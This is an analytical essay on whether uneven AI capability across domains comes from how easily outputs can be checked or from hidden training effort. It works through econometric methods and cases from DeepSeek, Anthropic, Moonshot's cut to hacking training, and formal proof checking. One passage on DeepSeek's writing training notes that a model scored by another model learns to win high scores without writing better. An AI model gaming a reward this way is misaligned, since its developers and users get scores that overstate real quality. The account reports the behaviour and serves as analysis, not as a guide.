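METR may have seen the figures that a study of uneven capability needs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic offered, which includes "training compute in each domain". "Domain" here could mean a subject, such as coding, or a stage of training, such as reinforcement learning. Either way, Anthropic has more detailed records than a company total.

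METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. If an evaluator inside the company couldn't confirm a split between two such broad purposes, outsiders are unlikely to learn how the company divides computing power between coding and contract drafting.

Hidden training effort also makes METR's own estimate harder to interpret. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much each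 company trains on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR doesn't accept payment for these assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it can't do them without a company's cooperation.

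If companies withhold training details to avoid helping rivals, as they say, they will probably hide their most productive training first. The figures they do release may then understate effort most in the domains where AI is strongest.

### How hidden effort creates a false effect

Leaving effort out of a regression biases the estimated effect of verifiability by a predictable amount:

bias = (effect of effort on capability) × (slope of effort on verifiability)

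The slope is how much effort rises, on average, when verifiability rises by one unit. Suppose verifiability has no direct effect on capability, each unit of effort adds 10 points of capability, and effort rises by 2 units with each unit of verifiability.

| Verifiability | Effort (hidden) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 |

An analyst who can't see the middle column finds 20 more points of capability for each additional unit of verifiability. The formula also gives 10 × 2 = 20.

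The 20 points are wrong as an estimate of the direct effect of easy checking. If easy checking attracted the training effort, though, they are a good estimate of its total effect.

The bias can also change over time. Suppose developers shift towards office work that is harder to check, so that effort rises by only 1 unit with each unit of verifiability. The apparent effect then drops to 10 points, and an analyst might conclude that verifiability matters half as much as it used to, although it never had a direct effect. If hard-to-check domains later received more effort than easy ones, the slope would become negative and could hide a real benefit of easy checking.

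### How strong hidden effort would have to be

Analysts who can't measure effort can still calculate how influential it would have to be to overturn their result. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett describe a hidden factor's strength with two shares: how much of the variation in the supposed cause it accounts for, and how much of the variation in the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained. Their *robustness value* is how large both shares would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

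robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

Here *f*² is the square of the estimate's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the degrees of freedom. In a regression with one predictor, the degrees of freedom are the number of cases minus two. With 20 independent domains and a t-statistic of 3, *f*² is 9/18, or 0.5, and the robustness value is also 0.5. To eliminate the effect, hidden effort would have to explain half the variation in verifiability and half the unexplained variation in capability. If it explained only about 18% of each, the effect would stop being statistically significant at the 5% level.

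A robustness value of 50% shouldn't reassure anyone here, though it would reassure researchers in many fields, because effort might account for 90% of the variation in verifiability, as it did in the invented table of six domains. Effort would then need to account for only about 6% of the unexplained variation in capability to eliminate the estimated effect of verifiability.

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend judging such numbers against a factor that researchers have measured. They reanalysed a survey of refugees from Darfur, which had found that people injured in the violence were more likely to favour peace. The robustness value was only 14%. Gender strongly affected both who suffered violence and what people thought about peace, yet even a hidden factor three times as strong would not have eliminated the effect. An analyst of AI could use the amount of published data for this comparison,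 but it is quite possible that training effort is several times as strong.

Emily Oster's method, from *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (2019), uses the change in an estimate after adding the available controls to gauge how much hidden factors could change it. Suppose controlling for published data and task length reduces the effect of verifiability from 20 points to 15 and raises the share of variation explained from 50% to 70%. Oster suggests assuming that a regression with every relevant factor would explain 1.3 times as much as the one with the available controls, which is 91% here. The measured controls removed 5 points while explaining an extra 20% of the variation. If hidden factors are related to verifiability in the same proportion, a simplified, approximate version of her formula implies that the remaining 21% would remove about 5.25 more points, leaving an effect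 of about 9.75. To reduce the effect to zero, hidden factors would have to be about 2.9 times as closely related to verifiability as the measured ones.

The usual reason for treating a ratio above 1 as a sign of a robust result does not hold for AI. Economists often read the ratio this way because researchers usually try to measure the most important factors first. In AI, training effort may well be the most important control, and it is missing because companies keep it secret.

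### Bounds on the effect

The econometrician Charles Manski took a more cautious approach in work beginning around 1990, asking what range of effects the data allow before an analyst makes any assumption about hidden factors. Suppose that, on a capability scale from 0 to 100, the half of domains that are easy to check average 80 and the half that are hard to check average 30.

Nobody has seen how the hard-to-check domains would score if they were easy to check. Their average could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for all domains under easy checking is between 40 and 90. By the same reasoning, the average under hard checking is between 15 and 65. The effect of easy checking is therefore between −25 (40 − 65) and +75 (90 − 15).

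That range is too wide to be much use, but adding assumptions one at a time shows what each contributes:

- If easier checking never makes models worse, the effect can't be negative, and the range becomes 0 to 75.
- If easy-to-check domains would also do at least as well as the others when both were equally easy or equally hard to check, because they get more effort and better data, the effect can't exceed the observed gap. The range becomes 0 to 50.

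Both assumptions are plausible, though the first could fail if a new checker is noisy and rewards bad answers. Even if both hold, verifiability could still explain anything from none of the gap to all of it. An analyst needs information about training effort to narrow that range further.

Rough information about effort can be enough to show that verifiability has a direct effect. Suppose a regression that leaves out effort puts the effect of verifiability at 35 points. If the analyst is confident that effort rises by 1 to 3 units with each unit of verifiability, and that each unit of effort adds 5 to 10 points, the bias is between 5 and 30 points. The direct effect is then also between 5 and 30 points, which is a wide range but excludes zero.

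### Proxies for effort

Job advertisements, environment marketplaces and technical reports can provide rough information about training effort. Using them to set a plausible range is safer than using them as controls, because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the false effect.

**Job advertisements** are recent and name the profession, but an advertised hourly rate doesn't show how much training work a developer buys. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the rate that recruiters advertise for attorneys. That rate mostly reflects what lawyers could earn elsewhere, and a developer might pay it for very few hours.

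Counting job advertisements, instead of comparing rates, would understate training effort in domains where programs can check the work, because developers need fewer human experts there. Coding is one such domain. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, automatically turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 tasks. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the programmers' own tests served as graders. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading labs do something similar. A developer could therefore train enormously on code while advertising for few programmers. An analyst who used advertisement counts to control for training effort would then attribute to verifiability some of the capability that came from uncounted effort.

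**Environment marketplaces** list actual training tasks. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub and pays bounties for new environments, including ones based on well-known benchmarks, AI research problems and textbook questions. The hub shows which domains someone has managed to turn into training tasks, but it is much less useful for measuring effort, since most suppliers keep their environments closed and sell them under exclusive contracts. The number of listings is also a poor guide to quality. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be worth training on.

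**Technical reports on open-weight models** are the best of the three, because some of them give counts by type of task. Kourabi and Patel mention that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), also lists 50,275 tasks that involve searching for information, 5,908 that involve running code to solve a problem, and 4,417 general tasks such as planning a trip. Search therefore had about twice as many tasks as GitHub coding, even though developers are usually thought to care most about code.

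Even these counts cover only tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and they don't include the computing power used on each type. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks generally need more attempts during training, so 24,667 coding tasks could easily have taken more computing power than 50,275 searches.

It is also unclear how well DeepSeek's choices represent those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. What Chinese and American developers buy overlaps somewhat, and Kourabi and Patel think that the supplier Surge has sold to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. But they also describe most Chinese labs as at an early stage of scaling up reinforcement learning. It is safer to use an open-weight model's report to study that model than to draw conclusions about other developers. Anyone can run DeepSeek-V3.2 on new tasks and compare its scores with the published counts, although four categories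 from one developer are far too few to separate the effect of effort from that of verifiability.

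## Developers investing where training already works

Developers don't set training budgets at random, so even a complete record of every domain's budget wouldn't be enough to explain why capability differs across domains. When a model does well in a domain, it sells, and the sales pay for more training there. The early success also gives researchers a reason to expect that more training will work. High capability can therefore lead to more training as well as result from it, a problem called reverse causation.

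### A gap that grows without verifiability

Suppose two domains, A and B, start with 10 and 5 points of capability. In each round, the developer gives each domain one unit of effort per point of capability, and each unit adds half a point. Capability in both domains then grows by 50% per round.

| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
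| 3 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 75.9 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

The gap grows from 5 to 38 points although verifiability does not contribute. If A happened to be easy to check, an analyst might well attribute its growing lead to verifiability. The original 5-point gap could have had any cause, including luck.

A is still only twice as capable as B, so an analyst who measures the gap in doublings would see no change. The ratio grows only if effort increases more than proportionally with success, as when a company puts most of its money behind its best product. If the developer keeps the same total budget in each round but divides it in proportion to the square of capability, A gets four-fifths of the first round's effort instead of two-thirds. After five rounds, A is at 102 and B is at 12.

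Diminishing returns can weaken the loop. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that AI companies constantly move effort between areas, and that the effort for a new priority comes from work that was almost as useful. Companies that do this compare what the next dollar would buy in each area, so a domain where training has worked very well can lose effort once the easy gains are gone. This may be why one of Epoch AI's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks was shrinking.

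### Why a regression recovers neither effect

Outsiders would be lucky to get even yearly figures, and several rounds of investment may fit into a year. Over a period that long, capability and effort each depend on the other:

capability = *g* × effort + other causes of capability

effort = *h* × capability + other causes of effort

Here *g* is how much capability a unit of effort adds, and *h* is how strongly developers respond to capability. The table shows four invented domains in which *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 1.

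| Invented domain | Other causes of capability | Other causes of effort | Capability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| X | 20 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Y | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Both equations hold in every row. For W, 0.5 × 40 + 10 is 30, and 1 × 30 + 10 is 40.

An analyst who sees only the last two columns and regresses capability on effort gets a slope of 0.75, which is too high because developers put in some of that effort only because capability was already high. Regressing effort on capability gives 1.2 instead of 1. Adding more domains of the same kind wouldn't correct these estimates. Even if effort had no effect (*g* = 0), the same outside causes would make it appear to have an effect of 0.5.

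The two middle columns make it possible to find the true values of *g* and *h*. W and Y differ only in the other causes of effort. Y has 20 more units of effort and 10 more points of capability than W, and 10 divided by 20 is the true value of *g*. W and X differ only in the other causes of capability, and comparing them gives the true value of *h* in the same way. To estimate *g*, an analyst therefore needs what economists call an *instrument*, which is something that changes effort and affects capability only through effort.

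### What developers say about their choices

Developers' own accounts of why they chose particular domains are the closest substitute outsiders have for those middle columns. Developers may choose a domain because its outputs are easy to check, because it is valuable, or because models are already doing well in it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's report on its first well-known reasoning model, provides the clearest evidence that ease of checking affects how much effort developers put into training. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning heavily to mathematics and competition programming. An early version's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering because slow evaluations held up the whole process. As a result, the model was not much better at software engineering than its predecessor.

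Programs can test both kinds of code, so speed was the only property on Wei's list that was missing. DeepSeek planned to work around the delay by continuing training while the tests ran, or by generating many solutions and training the model to imitate the good ones. It trained its V3.2 model, released later in 2025, on GitHub coding tasks, so slow tests seem to have delayed this training by less than a year.

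Writing was harder to train because DeepSeek had no dependable way to score it. When one model scores another's work, the model in training tends to learn to get high scores without writing better. DeepSeek therefore used examples annotated by people for writing and similar tasks, and kept reinforcement learning on them short. In the last stage of training, it used scores based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The early version had trained for 10,400 steps on checkable problems alone.

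These decisions show that developers can put less effort into a domain because its results are hard to verify, but not how much capability is lost as a result. Training data also mattered. DeepSeek says that its base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

Anthropic attributes its focus on coding more to value and past success. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had at first tried to improve its models at many things, and coding stood out as especially valuable. One of the best engineers he had worked with told him that a new model had finally done something the engineer couldn't do. Customers adopted the model quickly, and Anthropic "doubled down".

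Amodei placed the engineer's remark a year to a year and a half earlier, in early or mid-2024. That was before the first reasoning models came out, so large-scale RLVR probably doesn't explain Anthropic's original lead in coding. This is hard to confirm because Amodei declined to say why Claude was so good at code.

Another reason Amodei gave, which applies to few other domains, is that a model that codes well helps the company build its next model. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he said that by early 2025 he thought coding models could noticeably speed up Anthropic's own research, and that he encouraged staff to try them. The tool they used became Claude Code. So coding was valuable to Anthropic beyond what customers would pay for it.

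Chance also played a part. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Claude Code began as an engineer's side project, and Amodei asked whether its creator, Boris Cherny, was forcing colleagues to use it. By January 2026, however, Cherny was describing a deliberate strategy. He called Anthropic "an enterprise AI company" and said its plan for general products had started with strong coding (Fortune, 2026).

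How easily results could be checked probably still influenced where Anthropic began reinforcement learning. Amodei told Patel that it started with mathematics contests, then moved to code and later many other tasks. Commercial value can hardly explain that order, since few customers pay for answers to contest problems.

All these accounts come from companies describing choices that worked. A developer that spent heavily on a checkable domain and made no progress has little reason to say so publicly, so the public record probably makes the link between effort and success look stronger than it is.

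When and where developers invest effort is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. If they invest because work is easy to check, effort should rise when a faster check becomes available, even if sales don't change. If they invest because of value, effort should be high in large markets before models do the work well. If they invest because of past success, effort should rise after a product does unexpectedly well. DeepSeek's plans for software engineering fit the first pattern, while Anthropic's account of coding starts with value and then moves to past success.

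### The same puzzle in human know-how

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI. Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, asked why people had become much better at computing and at treating some diseases, but apparently little better at teaching children or managing companies.

He accepted that money was part of the answer. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases, for example, because the patients are poor. But large rewards had not been enough elsewhere. Researchers had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer, though a cure for either would surely have been profitable.

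Nelson next considered the strength of the underlying science as an explanation. He and Edward Wolff had found that industries advanced faster when they drew on stronger sciences, but he saw that this left open why some sciences are stronger. He argued that a science grows strong when people can experiment on the technology itself and get "sharp and reliable feedback."

Scurvy is his simplest example. People learned that lime juice prevented it long before anyone knew about vitamins. Lime juice is a well-defined treatment that anyone can repeat, and it clearly worked. A new teaching method is hard to describe exactly, may work in one classroom but not the next, and may take years to show its lasting effects.

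This is close to Wei's verifier's law, but adds the condition that people can repeat what worked. AI training meets that condition almost automatically, because a computer can record every attempt exactly. That might be one reason models can learn so quickly from checkable tasks.

Breast cancer treatment is a more informative case than education. Teaching is social and hard to put into words, so Nelson could not tell from education alone whether poor feedback was the obstacle. Breast cancer treatments are physical and fairly well specified, yet doctors had argued for years about which ones worked. Nelson thought this supported his view that feedback matters independently of these differences.

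Nelson called his explanation preliminary, and it has the same weakness as ratings of verifiability made with hindsight, because he knew which fields had advanced when he judged how good their feedback was. Investment can also produce feedback. For example, he describes how factories turned work that had depended on managers' judgement into machine routines, which engineers could then experiment on.

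### How far economists got

Economists often distinguish demand from *technological opportunity*, which is how much progress a given amount of research produces. In a 1995 paper based on a survey of research executives, Alvin Klevorick, Richard Levin, Nelson and Sidney Winter counted an industry's own past advances among the sources of opportunity. Success can therefore lead to further success without more spending, because it makes later research more productive.

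*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) focuses on demand and identifies two forces that determine which workers or resources new technology serves. The *price effect* favours scarce ones, because the goods made with them are expensive, while the *market size effect* favours abundant ones, because more people can use the technology. Programmers are both expensive and numerous, so coding tools might attract investment for either reason, even if code were hard to check. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) adds that markets can systematically push technology in the wrong direction, so heavy investment in a domain doesn't show that it was the best place to invest.

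Pharmaceuticals gave economists a good place to test these ideas, because companies can aim research at particular diseases. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, begin with a model made of two equations much like those for AI:

rate of new drugs = productivity of research × research effort

research effort = annual profit from the leading drug − interest rate / productivity of research

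The second equation follows from competition, because companies increase research spending until another dollar would not be profitable. Suppose the leading drug earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and each $1 million of annual research gives a 1% yearly chance of a better drug. Companies then spend $5 million a year, for a 5% chance. If research productivity doubles, so that each $1 million gives a 2% chance, spending rises to $7.5 million and the total chance to 15%. At $5 million, the chance would have risen only to 10%, so half of the increase comes from the extra spending.

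Research spending in this model never exceeds the leading drug's annual profit, because easier research also means a rival will replace each new drug sooner. Once research is very productive, further improvements hardly raise effort. If AI companies compete the same way, *h* could shrink as training gets easier.

Acemoglu and Linn wanted to measure how market size affects the development of new drugs, but better drugs also have bigger markets. They therefore used the changing age of the American population as their instrument, keeping each age group's use of a type of drug constant and letting only the number of people of each age change. The baby boom changed demand for different drugs at different times, for reasons unrelated to chemistry. A 1% larger potential market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs, including generics. In the version they published in 2004, they report a large effect on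 non-generic drugs and on drugs with new active molecules.

This is good evidence that demand directs innovation. It doesn't show how much a given amount of research achieves, because the study counted approved drugs and had no figures for research spending on each type of drug.

Bhattacharya and Packalen (*Is Medicine an Ivory Tower?*, 2008) also tried to measure opportunity, using a database of 16 million biomedical publications. They estimated how promising each disease was for drug research from how often researchers used active ingredients discovered in different years. The estimates allowed for the fact that an ingredient's usefulness first grows and then fades. In their model, research on a disease is proportional to opportunity multiplied by the number of patients. They found that medical research responded to both.

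Their measure of opportunity comes from researchers' own choices, so a field could look promising just because many researchers work on it. As a check, they proposed looking at medical research that doesn't involve drugs, which new ingredients shouldn't directly increase. If that research also rises with the measured opportunity for drugs, general enthusiasm for the disease is probably driving both. An analyst of AI could use a similar check. Suppose a new program for checking contracts appears and developers buy more contract tasks for reinforcement learning. If they increase their spending on legal work that the program can't check by just as much, the program probably didn't cause the increase in contract tasks.

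The method still assumes that researchers divide their time optimally. This is a strong assumption for AI companies, which can be surprised by the success of their own best-selling product.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues looked for the effect of past success itself in a 2016 study of car-industry patents. Companies that had patented more combustion-engine technology went on to patent more of it, while higher fuel prices moved companies towards cleaner engines. Unlike fuel prices, a company's patent history is not an outside influence, so strength in combustion engines might persist because success attracted investment or because whatever originally made the company good at engines was still there.

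These studies are most convincing about value, for which economists found instruments such as ageing and fuel prices. They are less convincing about opportunity, and none isolates the quality of feedback, the factor Nelson thought mattered most.

### Why last year's effort does not solve the problem

Developers can spend more on a domain now because they expect training to work there later. Comparing this year's capability with last year's effort therefore doesn't establish that the effort caused the capability, even though the effort came first. The comparison would work if developers responded only to results already visible to the analyst.

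Suppose a new training method will raise capability in three domains by 5, 10 and 15 points, regardless of how much anyone spends on them. The developer learns this from small trials and spends $10 million, $20 million and $30 million on training tasks for those domains. A year later, an analyst finds that every extra $1 million was followed by half a point of progress. Controlling for starting capability doesn't remove this misleading correlation, because the gains seen in the trials had not yet appeared in any released model.

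The drug study shows the same thing in real data. The number of new drugs responded most strongly to the current size of the market and to its size five to ten years later, because companies could see the population ageing and started work early. Someone who relied on timing alone might wrongly conclude that the new drugs caused the market to grow.

AI developers can also anticipate progress. Amodei told Patel that performance on many tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, so a company should be able to train briefly and extrapolate. DeepSeek predicted that its next version would fix R1's weakness at using tools, because the training environments were not hard to build. But Amodei also said that he might not have predicted the "specific direction of code", and the popularity of Claude Code surprised him.

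Surprises like this reduce the problem of anticipation, but they don't provide an instrumental variable. Engineers liked Claude Code largely because the model behind it was good at coding, so the extra investment that followed was still a response to capability.

Lasting advantages bias estimates of the effect of effort even when developers don't look ahead. A large stock of published code makes models better at coding every year. Last year, that success led developers to put more effort into coding, and this year the code still improves capability directly. An estimate based on lagged effort would therefore attribute some of the published code's effect to developers' effort.

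Timing can still provide evidence of a loop. If unusually large budget increases regularly follow unusually large gains in a domain, developers are probably responding to success. The absence of this pattern would be only weak evidence against a loop, because a test with about six domains and a few years of data could easily miss one.

### When the loop counts as verifiability's effect

Someone who favours verifiability as the explanation can reply that if easy checking gave coding its early success, and that success attracted investment, then all the gains from that investment are part of verifiability's total effect.

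The arithmetic supports this reply under certain conditions. Suppose verifiability is another cause of capability in the four-domain example, that each unit of it directly adds 1 point, and that it is unrelated to the other causes. That point attracts 1 unit of effort, which adds half a point, which attracts half a unit of effort, and so on, for a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 points. A regression that leaves out effort would correctly estimate this total effect as 2. One that controls for effort would give 0.5, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect of 1.

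The estimate of 2 is right only because verifiability is unrelated to the other causes in this example. In practice, verifiable domains also tend to have plenty of data and paying customers.

What started the loop also matters. In the example where A and B grow by half each round, every point of A's initial lead grows at the same rate. If verifiability supplied 4 of the first 5 points, it accounts for four-fifths of the final gap, or about 30 of the 38 points. If published code supplied the whole lead, verifiability accounts for none of the gap, however easy A is to check. When effort grows with the square of capability, the gap can't be divided into fixed shares, because a small advantage from any source can decide which domain gets most of the money.

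The total effect of verifiability includes DeepSeek's decisions about software engineering and writing, because the difficulty of checking work in these areas directly limited its effort there. It includes Anthropic's decision to invest more in coding only to the extent that easy checking produced the early success, and the timing suggests that other causes contributed.

Even a correct estimate for coding might not apply to the next domain. Developers invested in coding partly because better coding models speed up AI research, which a model that drafts leases well would not do. A new contract checker would probably attract less extra effort than coding's tests did and so have a smaller total effect, even if it improved training just as much.

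## Natural experiments and developers' records

Economists could use the age of the American population to study how demand affects drug research because drug companies can't change it. An analyst of AI needs a similar natural experiment, in which an outside influence changes how much developers train in a domain, or how easily they can check answers there, for reasons unrelated to how well training works.

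### What a useful natural experiment needs

In a useful natural experiment, only one of the suspected causes should change. If a company gets a better contract checker and triples its spending on contracts in the same month, the results will show only the combined effect. Epoch AI had this problem when it compared reasoning models with earlier ones.

The reason for the change also matters. If a company stops training on poetry because early trials went badly, training was already failing in that domain, so later weakness in poetry is weak evidence of the effect of stopping.

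The analyst also needs to compare the affected domain with one where training did not change, because most scores rise from one model to the next anyway. Suppose a developer stops training on chemistry for legal reasons but continues with biology. In its next model, chemistry scores rise from 40 to 46 and biology scores from 42 to 58. Chemistry still gained 6 points, but biology gained 16, so stopping left the chemistry score an estimated 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

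This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that chemistry would have gained as much as biology if chemistry training had continued. That is easier to believe if the two rose together in several earlier models. Spillover can still bias the estimate. If the missing chemistry training also held biology back, the true loss was more than 10 points.

### Instruments for effort

An outside rule that cuts effort in some domains could serve as an instrument. If the rule reduces effort by 20 units in the domains it covers, and capability there ends up 10 points lower than in similar domains, the estimated effect is half a point per unit of effort. Developers' habit of investing where training works doesn't distort this estimate, provided they had no say in which domains the rule covers.

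The estimate is wrong if the rule affects capability other than through effort. If the rule also makes models refuse some test questions, and the refusals account for 4 of the 10 points lost, the true effect of effort is 0.3 points per unit, not 0.5. The error is the size of the side effect divided by the change in effort, here 4/20. If the rule reduced effort by only 2 units, the same side effect would produce an error of 2 points per unit. Instruments that barely change effort can produce large errors even when their side effects are small.

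Safety rules are the most promising candidate for a natural experiment, because a company may avoid training on hacking or dangerous biology regardless of how easy the answers are to check. But companies tend to worry about a dangerous skill once models start to get good at it, so the timing of a rule may depend on capability. Safety measures also often include training models to refuse, which lowers scores without removing any skill, so the analyst needs results from a version that doesn't refuse.

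**Legal limits** are often poor tests of how developers' effort affects capability, because they mainly change the available data. Copyright and privacy law, for example, restrict which books or medical records a developer can use. A ban on selling AI legal advice would be a better test because it would make legal skills less profitable without removing any published law. However, developers sell worldwide, so a ban in one state might hardly change their budgets.

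Staff interests may favour the domains where answers are easiest to check, even though they can look almost random from outside, as when someone at OpenAI selected chess games for GPT-4's training. AI researchers probably enjoy problems with quick, clear feedback, and many have backgrounds in mathematics or programming contests. The arrival or departure of one enthusiast would be a more useful natural experiment, as long as the person didn't leave because the project was failing.

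### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot made a change of the first kind when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and it could not recall the model after that.

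According to Moonshot's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became better at exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in *mid-training*, a stage between the initial training on general text and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

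Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same release and includes the score of the previous model, Kimi K3.

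| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The 90.5% score came from an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro, a much better comparison than K3. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power used for later training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Any of those changes could have contributed to the improvement over K3.

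Both versions of K3.1 Pro faced equally checkable tasks, because an exploit either runs the chosen code or doesn't. If verifiability alone determined capability, removing the material would have made no difference. The 9.5-point drop is therefore evidence that training effort, or the data that came with it, affects capability independently of verifiability.

The drop also looks smaller than it is because the scores are near the maximum. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The drop is 17% as large as the rise from K3 to the unreleased version when measured in percentage points, but 27% as large when measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

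Even so, most of the skill remained. General coding practice probably explains much of this, since anyone who writes an exploit must first read and debug unfamiliar code. An analyst who recorded Moonshot's effort on hacking as zero would miss most of the training behind the score. The initial training text may also have included writing about security.

The 9.5-point loss can't be converted into an effect per unit of effort, because Moonshot gave no figures for how much data or computing power it removed. The same loss would suggest a much stronger effect if the company had cut 1% of training than if it had cut 20%. The company also removed text and reinforcement learning tasks together, so the result doesn't separate the effects of data and practice.

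The case also does not show whether effort matters more than verifiability, or whether their effects multiply, because verifiability was high throughout. Testing that would require a similar cut in a domain where results are hard to check. For instance, a developer worried about manipulation might remove training on persuasive writing and publish the model's scores with and without that training.

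The difference could also be due to chance. The published percentages fit a test with as few as 21 tasks, since 19 out of 21 is 90.5% and 17 out of 21 is 81.0%. If the versions differed on only two tasks, the same version would do better on both by luck half the time. With 210 tasks, the difference would be 20 tasks, and luck would be a poor explanation. Even then, the difference could come from variation between training runs, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models and Moonshot compared only one run of each kind.

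Outsiders can test the released model but not the version that kept the security material. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Running K3.1 Pro on the same test would help confirm the large improvement over K3, but not the 9.5-point drop.

### Formal proof checking in mathematics

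The reverse experiment would make work in a domain easier to check while effort stayed the same. The closest example is formal proof checking, in which a mathematician writes a proof in a language such as Lean and a program verifies every step. A referee may need months to check a long proof and still miss a mistake, but the program is fast and almost never accepts an invalid step. However, it gives no partial credit, and a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

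Mathematicians developed these tools for their own reasons. Nicolaas de Bruijn began the Automath system in the late 1960s, and Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Volunteers started Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, in 2017, when AI companies had little interest in it.

Excellent proof checkers existed for decades while AI remained poor at proving theorems, which counts against verifiability as a sufficient cause. One could reply that a checker is useless for training until some model can produce an occasional correct proof, as we would expect if the causes combine multiplicatively.

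Effort then rose along with the use of proof checkers. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model to write formal proofs. Google DeepMind later trained a system called AlphaProof on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean had been available for years, but the better models, the translated problems and the computing power were new, so AlphaProof's success doesn't isolate the direct effect of easier checking. It is better evidence of the total effect, because DeepMind could hardly have trained on millions of unsolved problems without an automatic checker.

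In spring 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had people grade leading models' written proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models in their first round averaged under 5%, although several were very good at contests that ask only for a number. This fits the verifiability explanation, since a number is much easier to check than a written proof. But in July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with ordinary written proofs, not Lean. DeepMind said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques, more theorem-proving data and a curated set of good solutions. Effort and data had again changed along with any improvement in how the companies scored proofs, so these results don't isolate the effect of verifiability.

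Comparing branches of mathematics might work better. For years, Mathlib covered algebra far more thoroughly than partial differential equations, partly because of what its volunteers enjoyed. An analyst could have people grade models' proofs, written in ordinary prose, in several branches, then see whether scores rose faster in a branch after Mathlib gained the definitions that branch needed. A test in Lean would also reward familiarity with the language.

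This comparison has two weaknesses. A library of formal proofs is training data as well as a means of checking, so both factors change at once. AI companies also now pay for formalisation or automate it, so they can choose the branches where they expect training to work. Branches that volunteers formalised before companies took an interest are safer cases, but the analyst would still need to know whether companies later trained more on them.

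### Comparing developers with different priorities

Comparing developers within a domain holds many properties of the domain constant, including its published data, the structure of its tasks, and how hard its outputs are to check in general. For example, if Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in how well they draft contracts, the general difficulty of checking contracts can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both companies.

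A regression does this for many domains at once with *fixed effects*:

capability = domain effect + developer effect + *g* × effort + error

The domain effect absorbs everything that is the same for all developers in a domain, and the developer effect absorbs everything that helps one developer equally in all domains, such as a better base model. The regression then estimates *g*, the effect of a unit of effort, from cases where a developer puts more or less effort into a domain than its usual level and other developers' effort there would predict.

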